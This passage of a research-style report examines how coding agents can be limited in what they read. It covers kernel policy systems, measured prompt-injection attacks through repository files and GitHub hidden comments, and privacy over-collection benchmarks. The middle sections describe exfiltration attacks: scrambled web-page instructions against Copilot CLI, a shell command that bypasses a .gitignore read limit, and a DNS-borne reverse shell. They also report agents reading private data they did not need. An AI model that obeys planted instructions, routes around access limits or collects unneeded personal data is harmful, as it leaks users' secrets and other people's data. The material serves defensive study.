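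It is hard to decide what the reply may contain. Suppose the agent adds an argument to a function that a confidential reaction model calls. The build fails, and the error message quotes the line of the model that contains the outdated call. If the broker returns the message, the agent can see how to repair its edit, but it also receives a line of the confidential model, and further failures could reveal more. If the broker reports only that the build failed, the agent has to guess why. As a compromise, the broker could return the line number and type of error without the quoted code, although the agent would have less information to use in the repair.

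The filter therefore determines how much protection the broker provides, but a stricter filter makes the edit-build-fix loop, the reason for using an agent, work less well. A person, rather than the agent, also has to maintain the build recipe.

Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits. A broker doesn't suit a group that wants the agent's help developing the confidential models. For now, Roy has kept the original arrangement, accepts the quoted lines in error messages, and hasn't blocked the compiler route.

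The built program can also reveal information, because it contains the models' numerical constants and routine names. A debug build also contains file paths. Removing the names and debugging information leaves the constants, which someone could still try to extract.

### What kernel-level systems can express

To enforce Roy's rule fully, a check would have to run when a program opens the file and identify which program will use the text. It would have to stop any programs the reader starts from inheriting its permission, and limit what the reader can return. The agent also mustn't be able to gain access just by starting the compiler. Roy found no system that meets this last condition. PORTICO, the system in *Lingering Authority* (2026), limits how long an agent may use a file but doesn't account for a second reader such as the compiler.

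*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a system that enforces rules inside the Linux kernel. The system attaches labels to processes, files and network addresses, and copies them when one process starts another or when data moves. A process that reads a .env file, for example, receives that file's label, and a rule can then block the process from connecting to an outside server. A privileged program loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions during its work but can't weaken the ones already in place.

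These rules apply even when the agent acts indirectly. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 simulated sequences of coding work, some of which hid a forbidden action inside a script or another file. A language model judged 75.8% of ActPlane's outcomes correct, compared with 45% to 49% for three systems that check only the agent's tool calls. ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

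An ActPlane rule could block the harness and all its descendant processes from reading the solver's protected folder. This would cover scripts and renamed files, along with the hooks and local tool servers that Roy's sandbox and permission rules miss. But the compiler also descends from the harness, so it inherits the agent's label and can't read the files either. ActPlane allows an exception for a named program, which would make the build work again, but the agent could then run the compiler and read whatever it prints.

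ActPlane doesn't inspect file contents, so it can't distinguish an error message that quotes one line from a printout of the whole file. A stricter rule could forbid any process that has received protected data from using the network. But if the label passed with the compiler's output to the harness, this rule would also cut the agent off from its model.

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model instead of fixed rules to decide cases that a preset policy doesn't cover. The model judges file accesses and network requests before they take effect, based on the task, the tool call and the agent's stated reason. This resembles Byun and colleagues' third method, inferring the purpose from context. In tests with 340 attacks, AgentBouncer reduced the attacks' success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed.

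AgentBouncer could still fail to distinguish the compiler from the agent in Roy's case. It saves each decision for the rest of the session by operation, file and access mode, but not by program. If it allowed the compiler to read a confidential model, a later read by another program could match the saved decision. Joos and Pradel also assume that the model provider is trustworthy, so their system aims to keep sensitive files from attackers and doesn't treat the provider's copy as a leak. Roy wants to keep the confidential models from the provider too.

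## Instructions planted in repository files

Roy wanted to keep certain files from the agent because their contents were valuable, but a file can also be worth withholding because an attacker has written it to mislead the agent. Planted text can influence the model only once it enters the context, so an agent that reads fewer files should encounter fewer attacks. Studies from 2026 support this only in part, because attackers tend to choose places the agent will read anyway, and some attacks work even if the agent never reads the file that carries them.

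### How a file can redirect an agent

A repository contains plenty of text that a programmer would normally follow, such as the setup steps in a README or a comment on how to edit a function. An attacker imitates that text. The attacker may be the project's owner, a contributor whose change the owner accepted, or someone who has broken into a package that the project depends on. The effect depends on where the attacker puts the text:

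| Location | How it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Rules file | The harness loads it automatically, and the model treats it as standing instructions |
| README or other documentation | The agent opens it to learn about the project and follows what looks like a setup step |
| Code comment | The agent reads it while studying the code and takes it for a note from the developers |
| Test or build configuration | The agent runs it as part of the task, with or without reading it |
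| Harness settings | The harness runs a command listed there without consulting the model |

An instruction in a rules file, README or comment works only if the model follows it, but malicious code in a test runs with the user's permissions as soon as the agent starts the tests. Harness settings can also take effect without involving the model. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) describes a worm that infected more than 400 npm packages and planted hooks to run itself again whenever a developer opened a project or started a coding agent.

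### Whether the agent opens the file, and whether it obeys

Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, measured how repository layout affects these attacks. They collected 100 open-source repositories in ten programming languages and planted an instruction to run a harmless script, which printed two markers so they could confirm each success. They then asked OpenCode, running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (a 2025 model that anyone can download), to explain the codebase and its structure. Such an open-ended request encourages the agent to read widely.

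They split the attack success rate into two factors:

success rate = *R* × *C*

*R* is the share of sessions in which the agent opens the file with the planted instruction. *C* is the share of those sessions in which it then runs the script. Limiting what the agent reads mainly changes *R*.

The study used three entry points. For a rules file, *R* is 1, because the harness loads the file into every session. For a README in the top folder, *R* was around 90%. For source files, *R* depended on depth, the number of folder levels below the top. At depth 2, where projects usually keep their main code, the agent opened 86% of the planted files and the attack succeeded in 38% of sessions. Success fell to 24% at depth 3 and 8.5% at depth 4, largely because the agent opened fewer of the files.

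Modularity, the degree to which a project divides its code into separate parts with clear connections between them, had a different effect. A coding agent scored each repository from 1 to 10, and none scored above 7. With the instruction at the top of the README, Day and colleagues found:

| Modularity score | Agent opened the README | Agent then ran the script | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
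| 1–2 | 92.1% | 47.6% | 44.0% |
| 3–4 | 90.1% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 5–7 | 86.0% | 30.6% | 26.5% |

The agent opened the README about equally often in every group, so most of the difference came from how often it followed the planted instructions. The result is a correlation across existing projects, and modular projects may differ from others in ways the score doesn't capture. No one reorganised a project and retested it.

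The instruction's position in the README also mattered, and the most effective position depended on the formatting. When a plain instruction was at the beginning of the file, the agent obeyed it in 8% of the sessions that reached it, compared with 4% in the middle and 2% at the end. When the researchers formatted the instruction to resemble one of the model's own system messages, the figures were 6%, 7% and 20%. An agent that read only the top of each file would therefore avoid the most effective position for a disguised instruction but not for a plain one. These rates are much lower than those in the modularity test, although both tests put an instruction at the top of a README, so the comparisons within each test are more informative than the absolute rates.

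When Day and colleagues added a defensive rules file instructing the agent not to run scripts or commands found in repository files, attack success fell from 25.7% to 10.2%. But an agent that followed this rule literally would be unable to build or test many projects.

### The task and the wording of the request

The programmer's request also affects the risk. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted malicious code in 20 real repositories and ran Codex on them 1,920 times with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. The code was in a build configuration file, a test file, or a script that one of those files called. An attack counted as successful if a secret the researchers had placed in the test environment reached a mock web server.

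| Task given to the agent | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a requested feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a reported bug | 8.6% |

The highest rate is more than five times the lowest, although the paper calls the difference 4.5-fold. The agent also warned the user less often when running tests than when installing the project. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents treat test files as infrastructure and don't inspect them, whereas fixing a bug or adding a feature requires more selective reading and editing.

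This is a problem for the idea that reading less reduces risk. An agent asked to run the tests can do so after reading almost nothing, and the malicious code will still run. Reading the test file first would at least give the agent a chance to notice it.

The researchers also varied the wording of the requests, using styles drawn from 635 real prompts posted on social media. Very brief, underspecified requests lowered the odds of a successful attack by about 29% (95% confidence interval 2% to 49%). Zhu and colleagues offer two incompatible explanations. The agent may do less work and stop before it runs the malicious code, which would favour agents that do and read less. Or a vague request may make the agent explore more thoroughly and find that code, which would favour agents that read more. Requests full of typos appeared to raise the risk slightly, but the difference could be due to chance.

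Adding security rules made the agent warn users more often but did not significantly reduce successful attacks. Many of the warnings came after the code had run. Day and colleagues' defensive file worked better, perhaps because it prohibited the exact action in the planted instructions.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running tests was the riskiest task in every combination and produced the fewest warnings. Overall, attacks succeeded most often in Codex, with either GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.4. They succeeded less often with GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, so the result must depend on the harness as well as the model.

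### Hidden instructions on GitHub

The researchers in both experiments planted the attacks themselves. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026, to find out how often strangers plant attacks. They looked for HTML comments, which GitHub hides on the displayed page but includes in the raw text that most agents receive. Language models narrowed the results, and reviewers checked the remaining 5,251 by hand.

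| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | An agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | A team asks its AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | A form asks agents to leave the human's section alone |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | A false note asks an agent to approve an issue |

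Attacks made up 2% of the hidden text addressed to AI, and about one in 3.3 million items overall. Nineteen attacks tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent for an unrelated job, and eight tried to falsify its verdict on an issue or code change. In one of the 16, a user of a small game bot requested a new command that would also secretly award that user a million points.

The attackers seem to have chosen their targets carefully. Nineteen attacks were in projects run by major AI and cloud companies. More than half addressed an agent run by the project itself, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the project's setup. The typical attacker's account was nearly three years old. Some attackers were probably security researchers, because six attacks sent data to services researchers often use to prove that an attack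 works. Hidden text for AI more than doubled as a share of new items between June and September, but attacks showed no clear trend. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged.

Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks, and the other four carried out none. When the researchers removed the HTML comments first, no attack succeeded.

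Removing these comments reduces what the agent reads without anyone having to predict what the task will need. The agent gets the text that a person would see. But this also removes legitimate instructions, and in this sample it would discard 52 other AI-directed messages for every attack. The one platform that Nakibly and Babo found using this defence also disables every project's own coordination messages.

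Some of those messages, such as requests to add a project's advertising to other people's files, could be removed with little loss. The coordination messages are useful but risky, because anyone who can comment can imitate them. Owners, members and other project insiders wrote 94% of them, so a harness could keep hidden text in insiders' posts and remove it from everyone else's.

Filtering by apparent intent would be less reliable. The stronger of the two screening models labelled 1,019 of the reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 of them were. It classed the other 11 real attacks as attempts to steer an agent's writing. Removing hidden text doesn't stop attacks in plain view, which the study didn't count.

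### Agents in automated build pipelines

Many of the 43 attacks targeted agents that work without a programmer present. Software projects now run such agents in continuous integration, the automated service that builds and tests each proposed change, to sort bug reports and review code. Anyone with a GitHub account can start some of these agents by opening an issue, and the agents often have an access token that lets them change the repository.

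In July 2026, someone opened what looked like an ordinary bug report about access keys in the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The project uses an agent to find duplicate reports, and a hidden comment in the issue instructed that agent to copy its access token to a place where a later step might publish it. Nakibly and Babo point out that the maintainer and the agent were in effect reading different documents.

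An agent that sorts bug reports has to read text from strangers, so limiting it to what the task needs can't exclude instructions planted in that text. The other material it needs is much easier to predict. Levi's *GitLost* describes an attack on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run agents on GitHub. An outsider posted an issue in an organisation's public repository, and the agent disclosed data from the organisation's private repositories. Answering a public bug report rarely requires private code. Without access to the private repositories, the agent couldn't have disclosed their data, however convincing the issue was.

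GitHub already restricts ordinary build jobs according to where they run from. Khan explains in *Copilot or Coconspirator* that a job run from an outsider's copy of a public repository can't access secrets and gets only a read-only token. A job run from the project's own branches can have both secrets and write access. An agent answering an outsider's issue may run with the project's privileges even though an outsider wrote much of its input. Giving the agent the outsider's permissions would be safer, but a person or a separate program would then have to apply labels for it.

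Limiting what an agent reads gives less protection against attacks that make it report a false verdict. In one attack, the attacker told the agent that someone had already reviewed the issue and that it should report a pass. This requires no secret and no outgoing connection, because the harm comes from the agent's normal output. A project can reduce this risk by requiring more than the agent's verdict to accept a change.

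### The Copilot CLI demonstration

In October 2026, researchers at Adversa AI reported a similar attack through a web page. They asked GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, to read the page in autopilot mode, which lets the agent act without asking for approval. According to Heaton, the page contained scrambled instructions that safety filters couldn't read, and the means to unscramble them. The agent decoded the instructions and treated them as its own plan. The contents of `.env.prod`, a file of production passwords and keys, reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine.

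One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. When model selection is set to Auto, the user doesn't choose the model and can't see which one handled the session.

GitHub declined to treat the reported issue as a vulnerability because the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. It had responded similarly to an earlier report about a different flaw. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI downloads and executes malware* quotes GitHub's reply that the behaviour was "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk".

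GitHub's position leaves users to judge a page before the agent reads it, but they might not see the hidden text in a browser. Limiting the agent to what the task needed would still have let it read the hostile page, since that was the task, but would have kept it out of the password file, because reading a web page requires no production passwords. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers would also have prevented the loss.

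### The chance of meeting a hostile file

A simple calculation shows why reading less looks so effective at first. Suppose that one file in 1,000 is hostile and that each file is hostile or harmless independently of the others. The chance that an agent meets at least one hostile file when it reads *n* files is:

1 − (1 − 1/1000)<sup>*n*</sup>

The risk is 18% for 200 files and 2% for 20 files, so reading 90% fewer files reduces it by almost 90%.

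The rate of one in 1,000 is only an illustration. Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks in the READMEs of four of GitHub's two million most-starred repositories, or one in 500,000. At that rate, an agent reading 200 READMEs would have a 0.04% chance of encountering one. The true rate could be higher because their count excludes attacks in plain view.

A larger problem is that the calculation assumes the attacker chooses a file independently of which files the agent reads. Suppose an attacker can plant text in only one file of a 1,000-file project, and let *r<sub>i</sub>* be the chance that the agent reads file *i*. An attacker who picks a file at random reaches the agent with a probability equal to the average *r<sub>i</sub>*, which is 20% if the agent reads 200 files and 2% if it reads 20. An attacker who knows how agents work picks the file with the highest *r<sub>i</sub>*.

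That file might be the README, which Day and colleagues' agent opened in about 90% of sessions. An agent that reads only 20 files will probably still open the README early, so the README's risk stays near 90%. A rules file that the harness always loads has a risk of 100%. If the attack is in the source file that contains the bug, even an agent that reads only what it needs will encounter the attack. Reading less lowers the average of the *r<sub>i</sub>* but hardly affects the highest values.

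Limiting what agents read leaves attackers with fewer useful places to plant instructions. In the workspace study, a planted instruction four levels down succeeded less than a quarter as often as one at depth 2. If agents reliably ignored remote files, attackers would have to use the README, rules files and main source files, and a team can review changes to those few files more closely than changes to a thousand.

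### Reading less compared with limiting exits and actions

A planted instruction does harm only if the agent receives it, acts on it and isn't stopped. This adds a third factor to Day and colleagues' formula:

chance of harm = *R* × *C* × *E*

*E* is the share of harmful actions that get past the sandbox, network rules and other controls. Suppose a README contains an instruction with *R* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.4, roughly what gpt-oss-120b produced in the modularity test. With no other controls, *E* is 1 and the chance of harm is 36%. Reading a tenth as many files doesn't change that chance if the agent still opens the README. Blocking nine in ten harmful actions reduces it to 3.6%. Instead using a model that obeys one planted instruction in 250 reduces it to 0.36%.

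Some recent models may be about that resistant. In the outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, an agent that met 100 such attacks would have a 33% chance of falling for at least one. Resistance also varies. Developers may be tempted to use a small, fast model to sort thousands of bug reports, but one such model carried out 19% of the attacks from GitHub. Resistance to planted instructions also doesn't help much when the agent runs a malicious test that it has never inspected.

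Network restrictions work against both kinds of attack. Every success that Zhu and colleagues counted involved a web request carrying the secret, so a sandbox with no network access would have stopped them all. It would also have broken any installation or test that needed to download something. A list of approved addresses avoids this but is easy to get wrong:

- GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a flaw in the code editor VS Code, which checked for trusted addresses by matching text instead of interpreting the address properly. A researcher used an issue to make the agent read an access token and send it to an outside server.
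- In an attack on Google's coding agent Antigravity that Willison describes, the default list of approved sites included a public service that records whatever anyone sends to it.

The Antigravity attack also bypassed a limit on reading. The agent's file tools could not open a file because .gitignore excluded it, so the agent tried a shell command instead.

A coding agent can be attacked through a repository that contains no malicious code. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, demonstrated this against Claude Code. *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection* (Udinmwen, 2026) recounts that the attack was in a record in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, and that Claude Code ran it while trying to fix an error. This opened a reverse shell, an outgoing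 connection through which an attacker can send commands to the machine. A rule against connections to unknown servers could have prevented this, but reading fewer of the project's files wouldn't have.

Restricting an agent's access to private data is more dependable than trying to keep it away from hostile text, because the attacker decides where the hostile text goes but not which passwords and private repositories the agent can open. How practical this is depends on the agent's job. A team loses almost nothing by denying private repositories to an agent that sorts public bug reports. But an agent that repairs private code has to read that code, and if it also installs packages written by strangers, the team has to rely mainly on limiting its network access and actions.

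## Personal data agents collect without needing it: the PrivacyPeek tests

An agent can read private data it doesn't need even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a programmer asks it to fix a refund calculation. The agent opens a file of sample orders that someone copied from the live shop, reads several hundred customers' names and addresses, and writes a correct patch that mentions none of them. A reviewer who checks only the patch will find nothing wrong, but the customers' details are now in the agent's context, the transcript and the request sent to the model provider.

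### Tests of what agents send out

Earlier privacy tests mostly examined what an agent writes or sends. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a Reddit-style forum and GitLab, where programmers store and discuss code. Each agent received a chat or email thread that mixed the facts it needed with private facts it didn't. In one task, an agent correctly approved a proposed code change but also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence in its public comment.

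GPT-4o leaked something private in 36% of tasks. A privacy prompt with worked examples reduced this to 8.5%, but task completion also fell, from 45.5% to 41.5%. The prompt helped much less with software work. At least one model leaked on 29 of the 48 GitLab tasks without the prompt and on 24 with it.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues also asked the models whether sharing each private fact would be acceptable, and concluded that the answers overstate how well models behave. That holds for GPT-4o, which answered correctly 91.5% of the time but protected the data in only 64% of tasks, but not for the two Llama models, which leaked less often than their answers suggested. This difference is hard to see in the published comparison because its column of agent privacy scores appears to repeat the task-completion scores.

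In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) examined the requests that agents send to outside services. For example, an agent checking the weather near a user's oncologist might send the cancer hospital's full address when the city would be enough. Three older models included unnecessary private data in 81% to 88% of such requests, and in 36% to 76% when told to avoid it. Li and Xu's filter rewrites each request before it is sent. This limits the private data that the outside service receives, but the model already has that data.

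### How PrivacyPeek measures intake

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents at the point where data enters the context. Its 1,182 cases cover 16 fields, including healthcare, finance and technology. Each case gives the agent an ordinary request, a set of invented records and the same eight tools for querying, searching and reading the records, listing files and sending messages. The agent can take at most six steps. No case includes a malicious user, a planted instruction or a compromised tool.

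Before running any model, the researchers fixed a minimum scope for each case. They included an item only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it, and left out items useful only for confirmation or background. A case could have several minimum scopes, and the researchers checked that at least one allowed the agent to finish.

Each case tests one of seven kinds of over-collection:

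| What the agent takes in | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | A staff roster, during a check of a patient's blood sugar |
| An unrelated file with a sensitive name | 158 | A file of passwords and keys, during a similar check |
| The same document in another format | 145 | A loan spreadsheet, when the user named the written report |
| Records from outside the time window | 138 | A patient's full history, when the user asked for today's readings |
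| More fields than the task needs | 218 | A whole patient record, for two laboratory values |
| A source marked confidential | 163 | A judge's notes, during a review of a case file |
| Evidence for a sensitive inference | 143 | Purchases that suggest a pregnancy, during a check of loyalty points |

Several of these behaviours resemble how agents explore code. An agent that opens a source file often looks at other files in the same folder. Requesting every field is like printing a whole database table to learn one column's name, and loading a full history is like reading a month of logs to find one error.

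A text search can return personal data that the agent doesn't need. In one PrivacyPeek case, a bank's assistant had to check a single loan application, but its search also returned another applicant's unclear immigration status. A `grep` across a repository can expose customers' details the same way it exposes passwords.

### The Content Exposure Rate

A case counts as exposed if any tool result contains at least one item that the researchers had listed as outside the minimum scope. The Content Exposure Rate (CER) is the share of all cases that are exposed:

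CER = exposed cases ÷ all cases

An agent that refuses every request scores a perfect 0% on this measure. Zhang and colleagues therefore added the Helpful Content Exposure Rate (HCER), which counts only the cases the agent completed:

HCER = cases both completed and exposed ÷ completed cases

Suppose one agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and over-collects in 24 of those 80. Another refuses 60, completes 40, and over-collects in 12 of those 40. If neither over-collects in the tasks it doesn't complete, their CERs are 24% and 12%, but both have an HCER of 30%. The second agent's CER is lower only because it completed half as many tasks.

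Both rates record whether an agent over-collected, but not how much. A single stray address counts the same as a thousand patient records.

### Results for ten models

All ten models took in data they didn't need:

| Model | Tasks completed | CER | HCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | 7.61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 13.29% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 17.21% |
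| Qwen3-14B | 79.53% | 18.36% | 19.36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 22.51% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 79.95% | 21.07% | 23.07% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% | 30.81% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 30.50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 48.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | 53.91% |

Counting only completed tasks raised every model's rate, but by at most 3.1 percentage points, so refusals weren't hiding much over-collection.

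The agents' answers usually didn't reveal the extra data they had collected. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes implies that the answer disclosed none of this data in 64% of exposed cases for Claude Sonnet 4 and 92% for Llama-3.3-70B, with the other models in between. A test that checked only answers would have missed all of these cases.

The data was often still retrievable after the task. The researchers switched off the tools and asked a pointed question, such as whether any loan applicant had an unclear immigration status. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed protected information in 57.5% of cases. On their own, these questions are a poor measure of what a model collected, because in an average of 13% of cases a model disclosed a protected fact even though the researchers had detected no over-collection.

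Models that completed more tasks tended to over-collect more. The rank correlation between task completion and CER was 0.818, where 1 means identical rankings. But the correlation depends heavily on four small models that completed the fewest tasks and also had the lowest exposure. Among the other six, it was only 0.14.

GPT-5.1 is an exception to the pattern, completing almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with well under half the exposure. Zhang and colleagues highlight its results on the follow-up questions, where it disclosed protected information in 25.4% of cases. A correlation across ten models can't show that over-collecting helps an agent succeed, and every task here could be completed without it. A more capable model may simply make more tool calls, some useful and others not.

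The PrivacyPeek tests use personal-assistant tasks, so the rates may not carry over to coding. In these tasks, it is usually clear from the request which record the agent needs, whereas the request to fix the login bug didn't include a file name. The rule against reading for confirmation is also stricter than good programming practice, since a careful programmer checks what else calls a function before changing it. For code, researchers instead use precision and recall to compare what an agent read with the lines a fix required.

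### Privacy prompts and warning labels

Zhang and colleagues also tested adding a privacy instruction to the system prompt. The strongest version listed protected categories, such as health and financial records, and told the model to refuse requests to confirm such records about a named person. It lowered the CER of five models by 3.73 to 12.69 percentage points, or 24% to 43% of each model's original rate. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still over-collected in 36.47% of cases. The researchers reported this comparison using the CER, not the HCER, so refusals may account for part of the improvement.

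Newer models have superseded all ten, but a more recent experiment found similar behaviour. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with downloadable weights on 55 tasks, each missing one personal detail. The agent could get the detail by asking the user, checking a public source or opening a confidential account. To book a ride from the airport, for example, it could find the arrival terminal on a public flight page or in a travel account that also held passport details.

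The agents opened the confidential source in 30% of successful runs, although the other two sources would have been enough. The rate rose to 45% when the user was unavailable, which is a concern for coding agents that run unattended in build pipelines. A privacy instruction alone lowered the 30% rate by about one percentage point. Labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered it by seven points, and the instruction and labels together roughly halved it.

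Where a label appears may matter. Biéchy and colleagues showed the agent their labels before it chose a source. In 44 PrivacyPeek cases, the sensitive text contained a confidentiality warning, which the model could see only once the text was in its context. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exposure was 57% in those cases and 48% in the rest, though 44 cases are too few to show that the warning increased exposure. A note at the top of a customer file similarly comes too late to stop the agent from reading the file.

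Zhang and colleagues recommend enforcing the limit outside the model, for example with a database view that contains only the permitted fields. They also recommend that the people responsible for the work and its data choose the limit, not the agent.

### Customer records in a repository

Repositories can contain real people's data. Developers copy customer records into test fixtures (the sample data that tests load). Programs write names and email addresses to logs, and someone may have left a database dump (a full copy of the database) in the project folder.

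Data-protection law applies when an agent reads these files. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, counts retrieval as processing, along with collection and storage. The organisation using the agent is responsible for that processing. Hennis (2026), in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques*, reports that Spain's regulator made this point about client data in October and added that a user's permission doesn't cover other people whose details are in the files.

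The regulator's fuller guidance, the AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), concerns agents in general, but its reasoning also applies to coding agents. An agent that replaces an employee and consults the same sources doesn't necessarily process more data than the employee did. But if using the agent sends the data to an additional recipient, the organisation must tell the people whose data it is. A hosted model's provider could be such a recipient.

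Under the GDPR's necessity test, as its introductory recitals explain it, an organisation should process personal data only if it couldn't reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. The AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. Downloading the list would expose every other guest, but the organiser could say whether that employee is on it without sharing the list.

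Suppose the shop's refunds fail when a customer has no postcode, and the fixture contains 5,000 real customers. The agent needs the field names and perhaps one record with an empty postcode. It could get these from the database's table definitions and a query that returns a single record without the name or address. Opening the whole fixture would be easier, but the agent would also read 4,999 records it doesn't need.

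The AEPD also applies the test to each operation within a job. An email agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check grammar, and it doesn't need to analyse the message to send it. Likewise, the shop's test program may need all 5,000 records to run, while the agent editing the refund code needs only the test results. Roy wanted the same division between the compiler and the agent.

Organisations have further duties when an agent stores copies of personal data. The AEPD advises them to set strict retention periods and make sure people can still exercise their rights over data in an agent's logs and memory. If a customer asks the shop to erase their details, deleting them from the fixture does not remove any copy in a saved transcript.

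### When the need appears only after looking

The ICO expects an organisation to define its purpose and then work out the type and amount of information it needs. That order is difficult to follow when debugging. Someone trying to find out why refunds fail has a specific purpose, but can't tell from it which log entries contain the cause. A broader purpose, such as maintaining the software, would cover nearly every file, and the ICO warns against purposes broad enough to cover every possible operation.

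Regulators haven't settled whether an agent may open a log full of customer data on the chance that it shows the cause of an error. The ICO requires a justifiable reason for each access. An error at 10:42 seems a good reason to read the log entries from around that time, but a much weaker reason to keep a database dump where the agent can read it. This is only an interpretation, and Inside Privacy points out that the ICO's report says it isn't formal guidance.

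The rules may also change. In *Data Minimization is Imperative for the Age of AI Agents*, Frischmann and Schneier (2026) argue that agents need strong data minimisation rules because clicking "consent" gives people little real choice. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced on 4 December, in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), that several companies had agreed not to train models on private communications obtained through agents. The regulator is still assessing other data-protection problems with agents.

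Until regulators decide, a team can have the agent read data in stages. PrivacyPeek's search tool can list the fields in a record without showing their values, so the agent can then request only those it needs. A coding agent could similarly start with file names and table definitions, then search a copy of the log with customer details masked. It would open a real record only if it couldn't reproduce the fault any other way. The ICO suggests that an agent could ask a person for permission at that point, which would also document why it needed the data.

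Removing real customer data from the repository avoids much of the problem, because it doesn't rely on the agent to limit what it reads. For web scraping, the EDPB recommends considering synthetic data before collecting anything, and pseudonymising or filtering any data still collected. Invented customer records are safer test fixtures, but they may lack the odd value that caused the fault, such as a surname with an apostrophe. Pseudonymised copies can preserve more of these oddities, but they still legally count as personal data if someone can link them back to the customers.

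## Measuring what agents read against what they need: ContextBench

Listing what a task needs, as PrivacyPeek did, is slow for code. An expert takes about 40 minutes to do it for one software repair. *ContextBench* (2026) provides such lists for 1,136 real issues in 66 repositories and compares them with the code that agents retrieved. Its purpose was to find out why agents fail at repairs, not to protect data, but the same comparison measures the read set and the needed set.

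### How experts decide what a fix needs

The issues in ContextBench come from four existing benchmarks. The researchers favoured issues that few agents had solved and whose fixes changed several files in distant parts of a project. The results therefore come from hard repairs, which give an agent more reason to read widely than everyday work does.

For each issue, an annotator starts from the developers' accepted patch. The annotator follows the functions the changed code calls, the classes it builds on and the data that passes through it, and marks the lines the fix depends on. These lines are the gold context. GPT-5 then gets five attempts to write a patch from the gold context, with no access to the rest of the repository. If at least one patch passes the project's tests, the context counts as sufficient. A second annotator then removes anything redundant, and the two agree on a final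 version.

If all five attempts fail, two more annotators trace the code from scratch, and the three reconcile their versions. Some issues may be too hard for GPT-5 even with the right code, so the researchers also accept a context on which the annotators closely agree. On average, the gold context is about 460 lines in four files.

The researchers don't claim that this is the smallest sufficient set, because nobody can check every combination of lines in a large project. To check whether the set depends on the particular patch, they took 82 issues with at least two equivalent patches and traced a separate context for each patch. The contexts were about 95% the same. But those patches did the same thing in different code, so the check doesn't cover a fix that takes another approach.

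The annotators also knew the answer, but an agent starting from the bug report has to open some files just to rule them out. Those reads count as unneeded even if no agent could have avoided them.

### How the benchmark traces reads

ContextBench uses software to recover what an agent read from its log, which contains the commands it ran and the text they returned (described in *Agent Trajectory Extractors*). For mini-SWE-agent, which works entirely through shell commands, the software looks for commands such as `cat`, `sed -n`, `head` and `grep`, and records the files and line ranges they displayed. A parser then matches these reads to the gold context at three levels: files by their paths, blocks (whole definitions, such as a function or class) and individual lines.

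Before submitting its patch, each agent must also list the code it considers essential to that patch. The main published scores use this list rather than the log of what entered the agent's context.

The log-reading software can miss text that entered the context. For SWE-agent, it counts only views with an explicit line range, so it skips files the agent opened without one. For mini-SWE-agent, it searches the logs for certain commands, and a script that prints a file's contents isn't one of them.

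*RepoMirage* (2026), which tests how agents reason about repositories, deliberately excludes generated logs, temporary files and version-control data from its count of files accessed. This is reasonable for a study of how agents explore code, but the excluded material often contains customer details and old passwords.

### Recall, precision and F1

Let *N* be the needed set and *A* the set that the agent read or listed. The vertical bars count files, blocks or lines, and *A* ∩ *N* is the material in both sets:

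recall = |*A* ∩ *N*| ÷ |*N*|

precision = |*A* ∩ *N*| ÷ |*A*|

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines the two scores and is low if either of them is low.

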